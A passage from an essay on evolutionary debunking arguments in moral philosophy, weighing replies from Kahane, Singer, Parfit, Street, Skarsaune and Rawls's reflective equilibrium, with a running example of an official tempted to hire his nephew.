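3. So those intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, and people should not trust them.

The second premise is a moral judgment, and no brain scan could establish it. Berker concludes that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument. He is right that it can't support the moral premise, but the first premise still needs evidence. Suppose a study found that the town's hiring panel gave higher marks to engineers with a local accent. Everyone might already agree that accents are irrelevant to water supplies, but without the study nobody would know that they affected the panel's marks. Berker allows that neuroscience could play a more indirect part in moral thinking.

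Kahane doubts that selective debunking can be limited to the moral beliefs its users want to reject. Greene says it is uncomfortable to defend ignoring distant children when the only reason we feel so little for them is an accident of human evolution. Kahane points out that an egoist could say the same about helping nearby children, because an accident of evolution also explains why anyone cares about them. The same argument would also count against egoism, since evolution explains self-interest too.

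Singer tries to stop the spread by appealing to reason. He says that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not seem to be an outcome of evolution, because selection would not have favoured equal concern for everyone. Kahane replies with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone might tell him that his garden is nothing special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the grass in one garden is pointless, extending the project does not improve it. Likewise, if the evolutionary origin of concern for one's family discredits it, extending that concern to everyone through reasoning does not justify it.

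A utilitarian also needs an account of what makes a life go well, and the belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by natural selection. Kahane suspects that if people gave up every value that evolution had influenced, what remained would look stranger than utilitarianism. He also notes that these arguments matter only to people who think values are independent of human attitudes. If values come from what people care about, there is no independent truth about them for evolved beliefs to get wrong.

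### What the replies cost

The simplest reply to all these arguments is that the origin of a belief does not refute it. Someone once suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, anyone who rejects those views still has to find something wrong with his reasons. But this reply works only if the believer has reasons. If a belief rests only on an intuition that people would have whether or not the belief was true, it has little support.

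The philosopher Derek Parfit held that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude usually neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified. But he thought it does undermine the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. The official makes this mistake if he says that people everywhere put their relatives first, so it must be right. He would do better to point out that children need someone who is especially devoted to them. That is a reason for parents to favour their own children at home, but not a reason to favour a nephew who applies for an engineering job.

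Another reply compares moral reasoning with mathematics. People prove theorems about prime numbers with general abilities that selection gave them, although selection did not favour theorem-proving itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may similarly have come to think slavery wrong partly because they recognised, through reflection, that all human beings have equal dignity. Pellegrino likewise argues that a principle of impartiality is hard to explain by selection.

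If that is right, evolution has not produced all of the critics' values. But the comparison with mathematics has limits. Someone who saw three lions go into a thicket and two come out was safer believing that one was still there, and the belief was useful because it was true. Selection therefore tended somewhat to favour correct arithmetic, and mathematicians can now check one another's proofs. Nobody has explained equally well why true moral beliefs would have been more useful than false ones. A belief that selection did not produce may also have some other unreliable source. Singer blames Christianity for many people's views on abortion and suicide, and Nietzsche would have blamed it for Singer's concern for everyone's welfare.

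Street adds that people can examine some of their values only by relying on other values. If evolution has distorted all of them, she argues, reasoning about them is like cleaning something with dirty tools. Her critics can ask whether the same is true of beliefs about evidence. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Someone who accepted that result would have to say that even the reasons for believing in evolution depend on people's attitudes. The lion example suggests a way to avoid this result, since selection often favours true beliefs about one's surroundings, but selection would also have to favour true judgments about what counts as good evidence.

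Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realism can be defended whether or not pain is usually bad and pleasure usually good. If they are, selection has pushed people in roughly the right direction by making them dislike pain and the injuries that cause it, so it is not much of a coincidence that their beliefs about value are roughly right. If they are not, people are badly wrong about value, and realists can accept that selection is to blame. The weakness of this defence is that it never establishes that pain is bad. It shows how people who already believe this can explain why they are right, which will not persuade anyone who has begun to doubt it.

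In the last reply, critics accept that people have to start from the values they have and revise them a few at a time. The philosopher John Rawls called the aim of this revision reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgments fit together. The official may begin by thinking that relatives come first, that the job is not his to give away, and that he would be furious if a colleague hired a nephew over his own daughter. Learning how selection favoured concern for relatives may help him understand why the first thought feels so compelling. He might then decide to act on it at home but not at work.

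Kahane thinks that if evolution influenced some values more than others, people should lower their confidence most in those it influenced most, which fits this piecemeal approach. Singer objects that the method gives too much weight to existing intuitions, and that if it allows people to reject all of them, it hardly counts as a method. The more serious problem is that two people who start from different values may reach different results, and someone whose values are all mistaken could make them perfectly consistent without getting any closer to the truth. This is less of a problem for Street, because she does not think there is a truth about value beyond what such revision could reach.

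Campbell's own goal of human survival needs the same scrutiny. Selection explains the wish to survive more easily than almost any other value, so the fact that most people share it is poor evidence that human survival is worth pursuing. He could still defend his demand for humane conditions by pointing to what people suffer without them.
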